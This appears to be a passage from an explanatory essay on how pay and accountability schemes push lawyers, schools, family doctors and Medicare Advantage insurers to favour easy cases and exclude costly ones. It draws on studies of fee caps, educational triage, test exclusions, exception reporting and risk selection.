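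It is hard to establish how often lawyers do this. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar cite a laboratory experiment in which participants playing lawyers worked harder when their share was larger. The result supports the logic but is weak evidence about real practices. Krishnan and Kritzer argue that reputation restrains lawyers. In their Wisconsin data, about 79% of clients came through earlier clients, other lawyers, existing relationships or word of mouth, so a lawyer who served clients badly would risk losing future ones.

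That restraint works only if clients can tell when a settlement was too low. Other lawyers may be able to, but an injured person who sues once in a lifetime has little to compare it with. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar found that only 4.4% of 500 injury lawyers' websites gave any information about the usual fee. They propose publishing each lawyer's fees, recoveries and speed, using closing statements like New York's. They acknowledge that lawyers might respond by changing which clients they accept, the same objection raised against surgeons' report cards.

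### Laws that change the sum

Many American states cap contingency fees, particularly in malpractice cases. If the lawyer's share is capped at 20% instead of a third, the average fee from the million-dollar case falls from $66,700 to $40,000, and the lawyer refuses the case. The client would keep more of any award under the cap, but can't find a lawyer to pursue one. Uber, which faced more than 2,500 lawsuits from passengers alleging sexual assault, backed a Nevada ballot proposal for a 20% cap, which the state's supreme court blocked in January 2025. That October the company proposed a 25% cap on fees in car-accident cases in California.

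The effect depends on the cap and on the firm's mix of cases. Hyman and colleagues calculated how fees would have changed if various states' caps had applied to every case won by the firms they studied. Florida's malpractice cap, which allows 30% of the first $250,000 and 10% of the rest, would have cut the Illinois firm's fees by 45% and the heavily advertised firm's by 17%. A flat cap of one-third would have made almost no difference. These calculations assume that the firms would still have taken the same cases.

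Hyman and colleagues expect that they would not, and that people with small claims would lose out too, because large cases subsidize small ones. They mean that firms accept modest claims partly for the chance that one turns out to be large, not that firms knowingly accept cases at a loss. Firms cannot always tell at the start which case will pay well, so a cap on large fees makes modest claims less valuable to them.

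A cap on damages lowers the lawyer's fee by reducing the award instead of the lawyer's share of it. Shepherd gives the example of a patient with $50,000 in economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, and $500,000 for pain and other non-economic harm. At a 33% share, the fee would be $181,500. If the state caps non-economic damages at $250,000, the fee falls to $99,000, and a lawyer who expects to spend $100,000 refuses the case. For a patient with the same non-economic losses but $800,000 in economic losses, the cap would reduce the fee by only 19%, compared with 45% for the first patient. Retired people and children, who have little or no income to lose, are therefore the most likely to become hard cases.

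Survey answers from lawyers fit this prediction. Stephen Daniels and Joanne Martin surveyed Texas lawyers before and after the state adopted such a cap in 2003. The 60 who answered both times became less willing to accept three hypothetical clients, especially those with low economic losses. In a national survey by Steven Garber and colleagues, nearly 1,000 lawyers said that fee limits would make them less likely to accept malpractice victims.

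Evidence from actual claims is more mixed. Hyman and colleagues report finding, in separate research, fewer malpractice claims after states capped damages, including fewer small claims that the caps did not directly affect. An older study by Patricia Danzon found that fee caps had no systematic effect on the number of claims. Engstrom and Holland-Stergar object that Danzon treated all fee caps alike, although some, such as Oklahoma's 50% cap, hardly constrain anyone. That is a good reason to doubt her result, but the case against fee caps still rests largely on what lawyers say they would do.

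Fee-shifting laws, which require the loser to pay the winner's legal costs, make the lawyer's decision depend more on the chance of winning and less on the size of the award. Suppose each side's costs are $50,000, and the lawyer keeps the costs recovered after a win and pays the other side's after a loss. In the $100,000 case, the lawyer has a 90% chance of receiving a $33,300 share plus $50,000 in costs, and a 10% chance of owing $50,000. An average loss of $20,000 becomes an average profit of $20,000, so the lawyer accepts. In the million-dollar case, the chance of owing $50,000 is 80%, and an average profit of about $16,700 becomes an average loss of about $13,300. Kritzer argues that if the client has to pay the other side's costs after a loss instead, the rule works against the middle class, who must either give up their claims or risk their savings.

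## Focusing on pupils near the pass mark and removing others from the test

The No Child Left Behind Act, which President Bush signed in January 2002, required every American state to test pupils in reading and maths. States then judged each school mainly on how many pupils reached a standard called proficiency. A school that kept missing its targets faced growing sanctions, up to complete restructuring. As with the $200 bonus for each pass in the earlier example, such a school gains only from pupils who might cross the mark. It can also raise its pass rate by keeping weak pupils out of the test.

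### Three pupils and a pass mark

Suppose again that the pass mark is 50 and tutoring adds 5 marks, but luck on the day also shifts scores, with a standard deviation of 8 marks.

| Pupil | Expected score without tutoring | Chance of passing without tutoring | Chance with tutoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 65 | 97.0% | 99.4% | 2.4 points |
| Borderline | 47 | 35.4% | 59.9% | 24.5 points |
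| Far below | 30 | 0.6% | 3.0% | 2.4 points |

The school gets ten times as much from tutoring the borderline pupil as from tutoring either of the others, although all three would learn the same amount.

Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, model a school that weighs the cost of extra teaching against the penalty for failures. In their model, politicians who raise the pass mark to set high standards may leave more weak pupils too far below it for extra teaching to get them through. The change can only help the most able pupils, because they are no longer certain to pass. If the pass mark in the example rose to 65, tutoring would raise the first pupil's chance of passing by 23 percentage points and the second's by only 4.

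The federal law also required every pupil to be proficient by 2014. Neal and Schanzenbach point out that many of the weakest pupils would have left their schools by then, so this requirement may not have protected them.

### Chicago's two reforms

In 1996 Chicago began putting elementary schools on probation, mainly according to how many pupils read at or above the national norm. Separately, pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades had to reach much lower scores in reading and maths or attend summer school, and they repeated the year if they still fell short. In 2002 the federal law made Chicago's schools accountable for results on a state exam that had previously mattered little to them.

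For each reform, Neal and Schanzenbach compared two cohorts of pupils, each tested twice, two years apart. Little depended on the earlier test for either cohort, and only the second cohort took the later test after the reform. For the 2002 reform, they compared that year's fifth-graders, aged about 10 or 11, with those of 2001. For the 1996 reform, they compared pupils tested that spring with pupils who took the same version of the test in 1998. They divided the pupils into ten groups by their earlier scores, used the first cohort to predict how the second would have done without the reform, and compared the predictions with the actual scores.

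After the 2002 reform, pupils in the third to ninth groups from the bottom did better than predicted. The sixth group gained most, by just under 0.1 standard deviations in reading and more than 0.13 in maths. The two lowest groups did not gain. Three of the four estimates for these groups were negative, but only one was statistically significant, a fall of about 0.04 standard deviations in maths for the lowest group. Without the reform, pupils in these two groups would have had less than a 10% chance of reaching either standard.

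Fifth-graders showed a similar pattern after the 1996 reform. The middle groups made about a month's extra progress in reading, and the groups at either end made none. Sixth-graders, who also had to reach the lower marks to avoid summer school, gained more at every level. The third and fourth groups gained more than two months' progress, and even the lowest group, which had almost a 20% chance of reaching each of the lower marks, showed some sign of improvement. The contrast suggests that the position of the pass mark matters, but the threat of summer school also gave the sixth-graders their own reason to work harder.

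Neal and Schanzenbach did not observe how teachers spent their time. Schools might have chosen lessons that suited pupils near the mark, which would produce the same figures and could leave other pupils worse off. Ordinary year-to-year variation is a less likely explanation, because the pattern did not appear between the fifth-graders of 2004 and 2005, who were both tested under the federal law. The simple model also doesn't explain why fifth-graders in the third group gained after the 1996 reform, although fewer than 5% of them would have been expected to pass.

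Neal and Schanzenbach estimate that, if the other tested grades followed the same pattern, the federal law was leaving behind more than 25,000 Chicago pupils at any one time.

### How teachers sorted pupils

Researchers who visited schools saw teachers choosing which pupils to help. David Gillborn and Deborah Youdell, who studied schools in England, called this educational triage. *Below the Bubble* (Booher-Jennings, 2005) describes an urban elementary school in Texas where teachers diverted resources to "bubble kids", the pupils they believed were close to passing. The teachers there also gave priority to pupils whose scores counted towards the school's rating, and referred others to special education.

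Education Next's *Accountability Incentives* reprints Booher-Jennings's account of a consultant who told teachers to divide their classes into three colour-coded groups. Green was for pupils who would definitely pass, yellow for those who could pass with a little help, and red for the "hopeless cases" and pupils whose scores didn't count. The consultant recommended concentrating on the yellow group because it would give teachers "the biggest return on your investment".

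Neal and Schanzenbach cite similar accounts from elsewhere. In a Chicago school studied by Katie White and James Rosenbaum, staff aimed a new after-school programme at pupils near the cut-off scores. A staff member at a school in Rockville, Maryland, told the *Washington Post* that teachers had been instructed to cross off the pupils who would never pass and those who would pass if they took the test the next day.

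Booher-Jennings, in *No Child's mandates failing some students*, objects that people accept triage on a battlefield or in an overcrowded emergency room but have rejected it in public education. The comparison with medicine is also too favourable to the schools, because doctors practising triage try to do the most good with limited resources, whereas a school judged on its pass rate would favour the borderline pupil in the table even though all three pupils would benefit equally.

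These accounts are strong evidence that some schools deliberately rationed help. They cannot establish how many did, or how much the other pupils lost.

### A state where the weakest pupils gained most

Matthew Springer looked for the same pattern among about 300,000 pupils in a western state and did not find it. His study, published in Education Next, examined maths scores from the 2002–03 to 2004–05 school years. The pupils took tests every autumn and spring, and within days of the autumn test teachers received a forecast of each child's spring score, so they knew which pupils were borderline.

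He divided pupils into 20 groups by their autumn scores and measured each pupil's progress relative to others in the same group. In schools that had missed their federal targets the year before, the lowest-performing pupils gained about 0.20 standard deviations, roughly twice as much as those just below the pass mark, and pupils above the mark did not lose ground. In schools that had met their targets, the weakest pupils progressed as expected but those above the mark lost a little ground. Triage would have produced the largest gains near the mark and smaller gains among the weakest and strongest pupils.

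Springer's choice of baseline may partly explain why his results differ from those in Chicago. In *Study Finds No 'Educational Triage' Driven by NCLB* (Viadero, 2007), Neal objected that Springer had no scores from before the federal law. Springer compared pupils with others in the state who had started at a similar level, so his method could detect neglect in some schools but not neglect common to all of them. If every school had given less help to its weakest pupils, the average he compared them with would have fallen too.

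The western state also had fewer pupils with little chance of passing than Chicago did, since between 53% and 90% of its pupils reached the maths standard, depending on the grade and year. Unlike Chicago, the state was mostly white and rural, and its schools were smaller than usual. The sociologist Adam Gamoran told Viadero that it is easier for small schools to focus on every pupil.

States introducing the No Child Left Behind Act had some freedom to decide which grades would count first. In *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?*, Ballou and Springer (2017) dealt with much of the baseline problem by comparing maths achievement in a grade before and after its results began to count, using data from 2002–03 to 2005–06. In general they found no evidence that pupils near the pass mark gained at the expense of those far below it. They found some signs that the highest scorers lost out, but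 these were inconsistent.

This weakens the case that the federal law caused triage everywhere. But a grade that did not yet count may be an imperfect baseline, because its teachers may already have been preparing pupils for the next year's test, or the school may have moved its best teachers to a grade that did count. Two other studies cited by Neal and Schanzenbach suggest that triage occurs under other rules. Randall Reback found that Texas pupils made larger gains when their improvement would do more for their school's rating. In England, Simon Burgess and colleagues found that weaker pupils made less progress in schools where many others were close to an important mark.

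Davidson, Reback and colleagues found in *Fifty Ways to Leave a Child Behind* that small differences in how states applied the law, such as how large a group of pupils had to be before it counted separately, produced very different failure rates. Schools in one state might therefore have been under far more pressure than similar schools in another. The most plausible reading is that triage happens where schools are under strong pressure and many pupils have little chance of passing, and that Chicago met both conditions.

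### Removing pupils from the test

In a year group with ten pupils of each kind in the table, about 13 of the 30 would pass without tutoring, a rate of 44%. Tutoring the ten borderline pupils would raise the rate to 52%. Removing the ten weakest pupils from the test instead would raise it to 66% without any pupil learning more.

Florida introduced a new test in 1996–97 and left pupils in most disability categories out of their schools' results. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, used more than 4 million yearly records to follow pupils up to the eighth grade in six large counties. The share of pupils in the excluded categories rose from 7.3% in 1991–92 to 8.8% just before the test began, and to 10.8% by 1998–99.

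Figlio and Getzler compared the same pupils before and after the test was introduced, and at first estimated that it had raised their chance of receiving a classification that excluded them from the test by 5.6 percentage points. Because classification had already been rising, they then allowed for the earlier trend. The estimate fell to about 1 point for better-off pupils. It was 3.9 points higher, or nearly 5 in total, for children eligible for free school lunches, who come from poorer families and tend to score lower. Even the estimate for poorer children is hard to reconcile with the counties' records, in which their rate rose by only 2.6 points between the year before the test and 1998–99.

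The timing of the change is more persuasive than its estimated size. Fourth grade was the first grade in which a pupil's score affected the school. Among poorer third-graders not yet classified as disabled, the share who entered an excluded category the next year rose from 3.3% to 3.8% after the test began. The share among better-off pupils stayed at 1.9%, and no other step between elementary grades showed a clear change. Figlio and Getzler also found that schools with many poor pupils increased classification more than other schools, and that the increase was concentrated among pupils with low earlier scores.

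Some of these children may have needed special education all along. But it cost 1.9 times as much as ordinary schooling on average, and many states limit the number of pupils per special education teacher. So a school that gives a place to a child who doesn't need it may have to refuse one who does.

In Texas, a small change in results could lift a school into a higher rating. According to Figlio and Getzler, Julie Cullen and Randall Reback used these jumps in the reward to show that schools changed who took the test when they had a reason to. Money may also influence whether pupils are classified as disabled. An earlier study by Cullen found that financial incentives could explain nearly 40% of the growth in disability rates in Texas.

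David Deming and his colleagues followed Texas pupils into adulthood, according to Education Next. Pupils at schools in danger of the lowest rating were later more likely to graduate from a four-year college, and earned more at 25. Higher-performing schools trying to win a favourable rating seem to have responded mainly by exempting low-scoring pupils from the count, and those pupils were later less likely to finish college and earned less. The Texas system therefore seems to have encouraged better teaching in some schools and exclusion in others.

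A school can also keep a pupil away on the day of the test by suspending them. Figlio examined 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools over four years, according to Education Week (2006). In each incident the school suspended two pupils, so he could compare punishments for the same event. Lower achievers were suspended for an average of 2.35 days and higher achievers for 1.91. The gap grew substantially around the test dates, but only in grades whose results mattered to the school. Worse behaviour by lower achievers might explain the overall gap, but it would not explain why the gap grew at test time in those grades alone.

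In an earlier version of the study, cited by Figlio and Getzler, schools gave poor performers fewer and shorter suspensions in the "cram period" before the test. A school might want its weaker pupils in lessons before the test but prefer the weakest to be at home during it.

Making a pupil repeat a grade has a similar effect, because it delays the next grade's test by a year. Figlio and Getzler cite evidence from Brian Jacob and others that schools under test-based accountability may hold back marginal pupils. In Chicago the practice changed who took later tests, though it was not only a tactic by schools, since the district itself required some pupils to repeat a grade. Neal and Schanzenbach left seventh-graders out of their 1998 comparison because the previous year's rules had kept some of the weakest pupils from reaching that grade.

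Teachers can avoid hard cases too, by changing schools. Charles Clotfelter and colleagues found that North Carolina schools with many low achievers had more trouble keeping teachers after the state began judging schools on results in 1996.

### Participation rules and growth measures

No Child Left Behind required schools to test at least 95% of all pupils and of each separately counted group, such as disabled pupils. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would still have reasons to change which pupils they classified as disabled. A weak pupil classified as disabled might get extra time in the test. A school whose disabled pupils were likely to miss their target could also add stronger pupils to the group, such as high achievers with mild dyslexia.

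The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced the law in 2015, keeps the 95% requirement and builds it into the calculation of the pass rate. States must divide the number of passes by the number of pupils tested or by 95% of those who should have been tested, whichever is larger. Suppose a school has 100 pupils and tests 80, of whom 60 pass. Its official rate is 60 out of 95, or 63%, instead of 75%. The school can still raise its rate slightly by leaving out its five weakest pupils, but leaving out a sixth doesn't raise it further. The act also limits the simpler test for pupils with the most severe cognitive disabilities to 1% of all pupils tested in a state.

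States must still use pass rates, but they can also give schools credit for pupils' progress. Texas grades its schools from A to F on how well pupils do, how much they improve during the year, and how the school compares with others that have a similar share of poor pupils, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A school can therefore benefit from helping a pupil improve even if the pupil remains far below the pass mark.

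Neal and Schanzenbach compare two ways of rewarding schools for pupils' progress. An index counts a pupil who reaches a lower mark as a fraction of a full pass. This gives schools more reason to help weak pupils, but a school whose pupils start far behind still has to do more to reach the same score, which may drive its teachers away. A value-added measure rewards the average improvement between two tests and so allows for where pupils started. But value-added measures are noisier than pass rates, and a gain of 5 points may take far more work at one end of the scale than at the other. Schools would then still have a reason to favour the pupils whose scores are easiest to raise. Pay for percentile is a contract meant to avoid this problem of scale by basing pay on how pupils rank among others with similar past scores.

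A growth measure also changes which pupils a school has reason to remove. The school no longer benefits from excluding a low scorer who is likely to improve, but it still benefits from excluding a pupil who may be expected to make little progress, such as one who often misses school. A Florida official told Education Week that keeping low achievers away from tests no longer helped schools, because the state had based rewards on improvement since 2002, but this is true only of those likely to improve.

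### Off-rolling in England

English secondary schools can be tempted to remove pupils in the last two years before GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. A school's published results cover the pupils on its register in January of their final year. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, defines off-rolling as removing a pupil from the register without a formal permanent exclusion, or encouraging a parent to remove them, when this is mainly in the school's interest.

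In 2018 Ofsted reported that more than 19,000 pupils who were in their second-to-last year of school in January 2016 had left their school's register by January 2017. About half did not reappear at another state-funded school. Pupils with special educational needs were among those more likely to leave. The figures do not show how many schools pushed pupils out, because families also move house, choose private schools or teach their children at home. A pupil whose parents agreed to home education under pressure may have the same register entry as one whose parents wanted it.

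In 2016 England replaced its main pass-rate measure with Progress 8, which compares each pupil's GCSE results with those of pupils nationally who had similar results at 11. This gives schools a reason to help pupils at every level, but a pupil who stops attending and takes no exams can lower a school's average more than one who takes them and fails. From 2018 the government limited how far a single pupil's very low score could count against a school, so schools gain less by removing that pupil. It could not calculate Progress 8 for pupils who finished in 2025 and 2026, because their tests at 11 were cancelled during the pandemic, so schools' results for those years again depended on raw grades.

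## Excluding patients from paid targets in UK general practice

In April 2004 the United Kingdom began paying general practices for results under the Quality and Outcomes Framework. The Framework openly let family doctors exclude patients from their results, so that nobody would press unsuitable or unwanted treatment on a patient to meet a target. Some Florida schools seem to have excluded weak pupils from their results less openly, by classifying them as disabled.

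*Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2008) reports that about a quarter of family doctors' income depended on the scheme. In 2005/06 an average practice of four doctors could earn around £130,000 by fully meeting all 146 indicators. About half of the money was for clinical care of long-term conditions such as diabetes and heart disease.

### The payment ratio

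Most clinical indicators were percentages, such as the share of heart patients with blood pressure at or below 150/90. A practice's rate was

patients who met the target ÷ (eligible patients − excluded patients)

At first, a practice earned no points on an indicator if its rate was 25% or lower, and full points if its rate reached an upper threshold of between 50% and 90%. Points rose linearly between the two. Suppose a practice has 100 eligible patients, and 80 of them have met a target with an upper threshold of 90%.

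| | Met the target | Patients counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| After treating 10 more successfully | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| After excluding 12 of the others instead | 80 | 88 | 90.9% |

Excluding one patient who has missed the target raises the rate by 0.8 percentage points, while treating that patient successfully raises it by 1 point. A doctor who cared only about money would therefore exclude the patient if doing so took less than about four-fifths of the effort of treating them successfully.

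The sums at stake on a single indicator could be small. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2007), in an earlier paper also called *Doctor Behaviour Under a Pay for Performance Contract*, put the average value of a point at £124.60 in 2005/06. Recording heart patients' blood pressure carried 7 points, so raising the share of patients recorded from 80% to 90% earned an average practice about £134. But controlling high blood pressure carried 56 points. There were 65 percentage indicators in all.

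A practice could also change its rate by recording more or fewer patients as having a disease. The value of each point rose with the square root of the disease's recorded prevalence, so the incentive depended on whether the practice was above or below the upper threshold. Suppose the practice with 80 successes in 100 diagnoses 10 more patients and does not get them to the target. Its rate falls to 73%, and its pay for the indicator drops by about 9% even though each point is worth more. A practice with 95 successes in 100 could add 5 such patients, stay above 90%, and earn about 2.5% more.

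### The case for allowing exclusions

Leaving a patient out of a paid target was officially called exception reporting. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2012), in *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*, list the permitted reasons. Some were logistical, such as a patient having only just registered or a test not being available locally. Others were clinical, including an allergy to the drug, terminal illness, extreme frailty, or already taking as much medicine as the patient could tolerate. A practice could also exclude patients who refused the treatment or who had not come for a review after three invitations in a year.

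Doctors have a duty to respect a patient's refusal, and without exclusions each refusal could cost them money. Doran and colleagues note that under a Californian scheme some practices forced uncooperative patients off their lists. A practice has less reason to deny such patients care if it can leave them out of its target calculations. *The equity dimension in evaluations of the quality and outcomes framework* describes exclusions as a counter to selecting only healthy and uncomplicated patients.

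Earlier British targets for cervical screening and childhood vaccination did not let doctors exclude patients. A doctor who wanted a smaller denominator had to remove the patient from the practice's list. Gravelle and colleagues report that doctors recognized this incentive but that there were few documented cases of anyone acting on it, perhaps because removal did more harm to the patient than exclusion from a target would. The Framework made it easier to change the denominator, but it also let the excluded patient keep their doctor.

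Upper thresholds below 100% also gave patients some protection, since a practice could earn full pay even if a few of the patients it counted refused treatment. *Mind the gap* (2008) objects that exclusions and these thresholds together leave too many patients untreated. If a practice excludes 10 of 100 patients and the threshold is 90%, it needs to treat only 81 of the remaining 90 successfully. The study proposes raising every upper threshold to 100% of the patients who remain after practices exclude unsuitable ones. But then a single untreated patient would cost the practice money, and doctors would have more reason to press that patient to accept treatment or to find grounds for an exclusion.

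### How many patients practices excluded

Most practices excluded few patients. PsychiatryOnline's *Pay for Performance Gets Off To Rocky Start in United Kingdom* (2006) reports that a few practices seem to have relied on exclusions for high scores in the first year, and that about 1% excluded more than 15% of their patients. In 2005/06 the median exclusion rate was 5.3%. In 2008 Tim Doran and colleagues estimated that exclusions added 1.5% to the cost of the scheme and concluded that fears of wide abuse "appear to be unfounded", according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception reporting improves pay performance benefits* (2008).

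A 2012 study covered 8,229 English practices, nearly all in the country, in 2008–09. The median practice excluded 4.5% of patients per indicator. Exclusion rates were lowest for taking measurements (2.4%), higher for reaching a result such as controlled blood pressure (5.7%), and highest for giving a treatment (10.0%). One would expect this pattern if doctors were mostly following the rules, because a drug can be dangerous for a patient even when measuring their blood pressure is safe.

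Doran and colleagues could identify why patients were excluded for 37 of the 62 clinical indicators. Logistical reasons accounted for 40.6% of exclusions and patients' refusals for 30.1%. Most of the rest were for clinical reasons. The computer system stored only one reason for each patient, so refusals may have been more common. Practices in the poorest areas excluded a median of 2.9% of patients, only slightly more than the 2.6% in the richest areas.

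Exclusions raised practices' pay by about £30.8 million that year, or 5.4% of what they earned on clinical indicators. Most practices would have passed the upper thresholds without exclusions. More than a quarter of the extra pay came from two indicators, one for assessing the severity of depression and one for reviewing patients with psychotic illness. Many doctors found the depression indicator unworkable, and an official committee later recommended dropping it, so some of the extra pay compensated practices for a poor target.

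Even justified exclusions can make a published rate misleading. Scottish practices reported in 2005/06 that 75.6% of suitable heart patients were taking a beta blocker, a drug that is risky for many people with asthma. Gravelle and colleagues found that the figure was 54.7% when they included the patients the practices had excluded.

### Tests for gaming

Gravelle and colleagues used data from 916 Scottish practices to test whether practices excluded more patients when they stood to gain financially. They compared exclusions in 2005/06 between practices that had reached a threshold the year before and those that had not. They could not group practices by whether they reached it in the same year, because excluding many patients is one way to do so. A practice that had fallen short the year before had reason to expect that more exclusions would raise its income, especially since the price of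 a point had risen by about 75%.

Practices that had missed the threshold on an indicator excluded 8.55% of patients from it the following year. After allowing for differences such as patients' age, illness and poverty, Gravelle and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 7.25% if the practices had reached the threshold. About 15% of these exclusions therefore seem to be a response to pay. Practices had missed the threshold in a quarter of cases, so the effect on exclusions overall was much smaller.

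The pattern appeared in 60 of the 65 indicators, but was statistically significant in only 36. It was about half as strong, but still clear, when Gravelle and colleagues compared indicators within the same practice, so it is unlikely that the practices that fell short simply had sicker patients or a more relaxed attitude to the rules. Doran and colleagues found the same pattern in England, where missing full pay on an indicator was the strongest predictor of a high exclusion rate the next year.

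The evidence on recorded disease is weaker. Practices that had been above the thresholds recorded 3.5% more patients with the relevant diseases than they otherwise would have, which is consistent with the incentive in the payment formula. But in comparisons within the same practice, the difference was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. This may be because well-organized practices both meet more targets and diagnose more patients. Gravelle and colleagues nevertheless concluded in the final version of their paper that practices "acted on denominators as well as numerators".

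They also found evidence that doctors cared about more than pay. In 2005/06, practices were above the upper threshold in 91.8% of cases, and could have treated 11.8% fewer of the patients in those cases without losing any money. Practices may have done some of this extra work to guard against narrowly missing a threshold, but a practice interested only in income would probably have needed a smaller margin.

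### How practices decided

An exclusion made for money may still be justified. Interviewed about how they used the rules, one family doctor said the practice had not looked for patients on the maximum treatment because it had already met its blood pressure target. A practice below its target would have had a reason to look, and could have properly excluded those patients. Some of the gap that Gravelle and colleagues found may therefore be due to successful practices not recording valid exclusions.

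The interviews covered family doctors, nurses and practice managers. None of their practices had a written policy on exclusions. Clerical staff often entered the codes for patients who had refused, or had not answered three invitations, while doctors decided whether a treatment was unsuitable. Most interviewees described excluding a patient as a last resort and said they had to be able to defend each exclusion. Doctors were more willing to exclude patients from indicators they thought pointless, and the depression questionnaire was a common example.

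Most practices paid more attention to exclusions towards the end of the financial year. Some wanted to complete their records, while others checked which targets they were about to miss and then searched the remaining patients for valid reasons to exclude them. Two people admitted that their practices occasionally made exclusions they shouldn't have, and a few said that other practices abused the system. These answers are weak evidence of how common misconduct was, because people tend to understate their own.

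Many of those interviewed said that they kept exclusions low because the local health authority might investigate. But HSJ reported that the National Audit Office found almost half of local health authorities thought their processes for checking exclusions were not robust.

### Excluded patients and their later health

*Associations between exemption and survival outcomes in the UK's primary care* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2015) followed individual patients rather than practices. Its data covered about 2.5 million people with at least one of 16 conditions, at 644 practices between 2006 and 2012. Each year, 19% to 20% of these patients had at least one exclusion on clinical grounds or because they refused. This is much higher than the national rates because it counts anyone excluded from any indicator, including people who later met the target.

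Excluded patients were older than other patients, with an average age of 62 compared with 55 in 2011/12, and they had more illnesses. Patients with four or more conditions had 69 times the odds of a clinical exclusion and 5 times the odds of an exclusion for refusal, compared with patients who had one condition. This is partly because someone with four diseases is eligible for many more indicators, but also because targets written for one disease at a time can be wrong for a patient who has several.

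Patients with a clinical exclusion had a 37% higher risk of dying in the following year than patients with no exclusion, and those who had refused care had a 20% higher risk. Kontopantelis and colleagues adjusted these figures for age, sex, smoking, poverty and the 16 conditions. Because they could not fully adjust for how severe each condition was, and because terminal illness and extreme frailty are grounds for exclusion, the figures do not show that exclusion harmed patients.

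Many excluded patients received the care anyway. On average, 48% of patients with diabetes who were excluded from an indicator met its target in the same year.

| Target for patients with diabetes | Excluded patients who met it anyway |
|---|---|
| Blood pressure measured | 80% |
| Blood sugar under moderate control | 60% |
| Blood sugar under tight control | 29% |
| Treatment for early signs of kidney damage | 8% |

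Kontopantelis and colleagues suggest that a high figure could mean that practices excluded patients too readily, or that patients who had refused later changed their minds, with or without pressure from the practice. Some patients would also have had their blood pressure taken at a visit for something else. Whatever the reason, care clearly did not always stop when a patient was excluded.

The payment rules made early exclusion almost risk-free for the practice. If an excluded patient later met the target, the national computer system ignored the exclusion and counted a success. Suppose the practice with 80 successes excludes all 20 of its other patients, and 10 of them then meet the target. The other 10 stay excluded, so its rate is 90 out of 90. The practice can be penalized for those 10 exclusions only if somebody audits the records.

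### The personalised care adjustment

Scotland dropped the Framework in 2016. England kept it, and in April 2019 replaced exception reporting with the "personalised care adjustment". Practices now record why they exclude a patient: the care was unsuitable, the patient declined it, the patient did not respond to invitations, the service was unavailable, or the patient had only recently registered or been diagnosed. They need to send two invitations instead of three before excluding a patient who does not respond. The new categories make the reasons easier to check, but an adjustment still removes the patient from the denominator.

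Practices have also been able to leave the scheme for a local alternative. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* found that practices that left tended to exclude fewer patients and score lower on several indicators. The difference in scores was smaller after accounting for exclusions. This fits the view that pay encourages exclusions, but the data could not show whether the exclusions were justified, and practices that leave may differ from those that stay.

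For April 2025 to March 2026, England retired 32 indicators, moved much of the money to nine others on preventing heart disease and stroke, and raised the upper thresholds for those nine. Higher thresholds give practices a reason to treat more patients and also to exclude more. If 80 of a practice's 100 patients meet the target, the practice can reach a threshold of 85% by excluding 6 of the other 20, but needs to exclude 12 to reach 90%. Kontopantelis and colleagues note that exclusion rates rose when earlier targets became harder, and that either gaming or more accurate recording could explain the rise.

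## Attracting profitable members when insurers are paid fixed sums

Under capitation, an insurer receives a fixed sum for each member, must pay every member's bills, and keeps only what is left. It can try to keep more by attracting people who cost less than the payment allows for. Unlike a British family doctor, who can exclude a patient from a target and still keep the patient, the insurer cannot keep a member and exclude that member's costs.

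Medicare Advantage lets Americans on Medicare choose a private plan instead of traditional Medicare, in which the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. About 35 million people, 55% of those eligible, had a private plan in 2025, and insurers are expected to receive an average of $16,242 per member in 2026. These figures come from *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly review by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress.

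Medicare multiplies a base payment by the member's risk score, which compares the member's expected costs with those of an average person in traditional Medicare. The score depends on age, sex and similar facts, and on the diagnoses recorded the year before. To set the base payment, each insurer bids the amount it would accept to cover an average member. Nearly all bids are below a ceiling that Medicare sets for the county, and an insurer that bids below it also receives a rebate, typically 65% or 70% of the difference. The insurer must use the rebate for extra benefits, such as dental care or lower charges for members, although some of the money goes on administration and profit.

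### Selecting without refusing anyone

A Medicare Advantage insurer cannot turn away an eligible person who applies, but it can design a plan that some people will not want. Hospitals in Ellis's model did something similar by offering too many services to the mildly ill.

A gym membership is worth more to people well enough to use it, while people with cancer will care more about what the plan charges for chemotherapy. A shortage of cancer specialists in the plan's network will put off people with cancer but hardly matter to those who seldom see a doctor. The insurer can also choose which benefits to advertise, and where.

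Members who fall ill after joining may leave because many plans refuse to pay for doctors outside the network or require approval before treatment. Members who need a lot of care have the most reason to return to traditional Medicare. MedPAC cites several studies in which such departures left insurers with a more profitable membership. These findings do not show that the insurers wanted those members to leave, since networks and approvals also save money by preventing unnecessary care.

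Insurers may have set high charges for dialysis simply to save money, although the charges look like an attempt to deter expensive members. In 2022, about 90% of members with kidney failure in the main types of plan had to pay 20% of the cost of dialysis, the most that Medicare allows. But these patients were not hard cases for most insurers by then. Medicare's payments for them roughly matched their medical costs in 2018 and exceeded those costs by 12% in 2023. MedPAC also found almost no selection for or against people with kidney failure.

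Insurers can also gain profitable members without trying to attract them. People who avoid doctors even when they are ill lose little by accepting a restricted network, and they gain free dental care. People who want unrestricted access to specialists may prefer traditional Medicare, often with a second policy that covers its charges. Small differences in who joins can matter because a few people have enormous bills. Even after adjustment for risk, about 70% of people cost less than the average, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026). A plan that attracts slightly fewer of the most expensive people will therefore do well.

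### An overpaid member of each kind

Favourable selection occurs when an insurer's members would have cost traditional Medicare less than their risk scores predict. Coding intensity means recording more diagnoses than traditional Medicare's doctors would have recorded for the same people, which raises their risk scores.

MedPAC gives the example of an 80-year-old man with diabetes. In 2022 Medicare would have paid an insurer $6,726 for his age and sex and $1,284 for his diabetes, or $8,010 in all. If the insurer had also recorded vascular disease, it would have received another $3,620. Suppose one such man rarely sees a doctor, while another has average costs but his insurer searches his records thoroughly.

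| | Medicare pays the insurer | He would have cost traditional Medicare | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely sees a doctor (favourable selection) | $8,010 | $7,300 | $710 |
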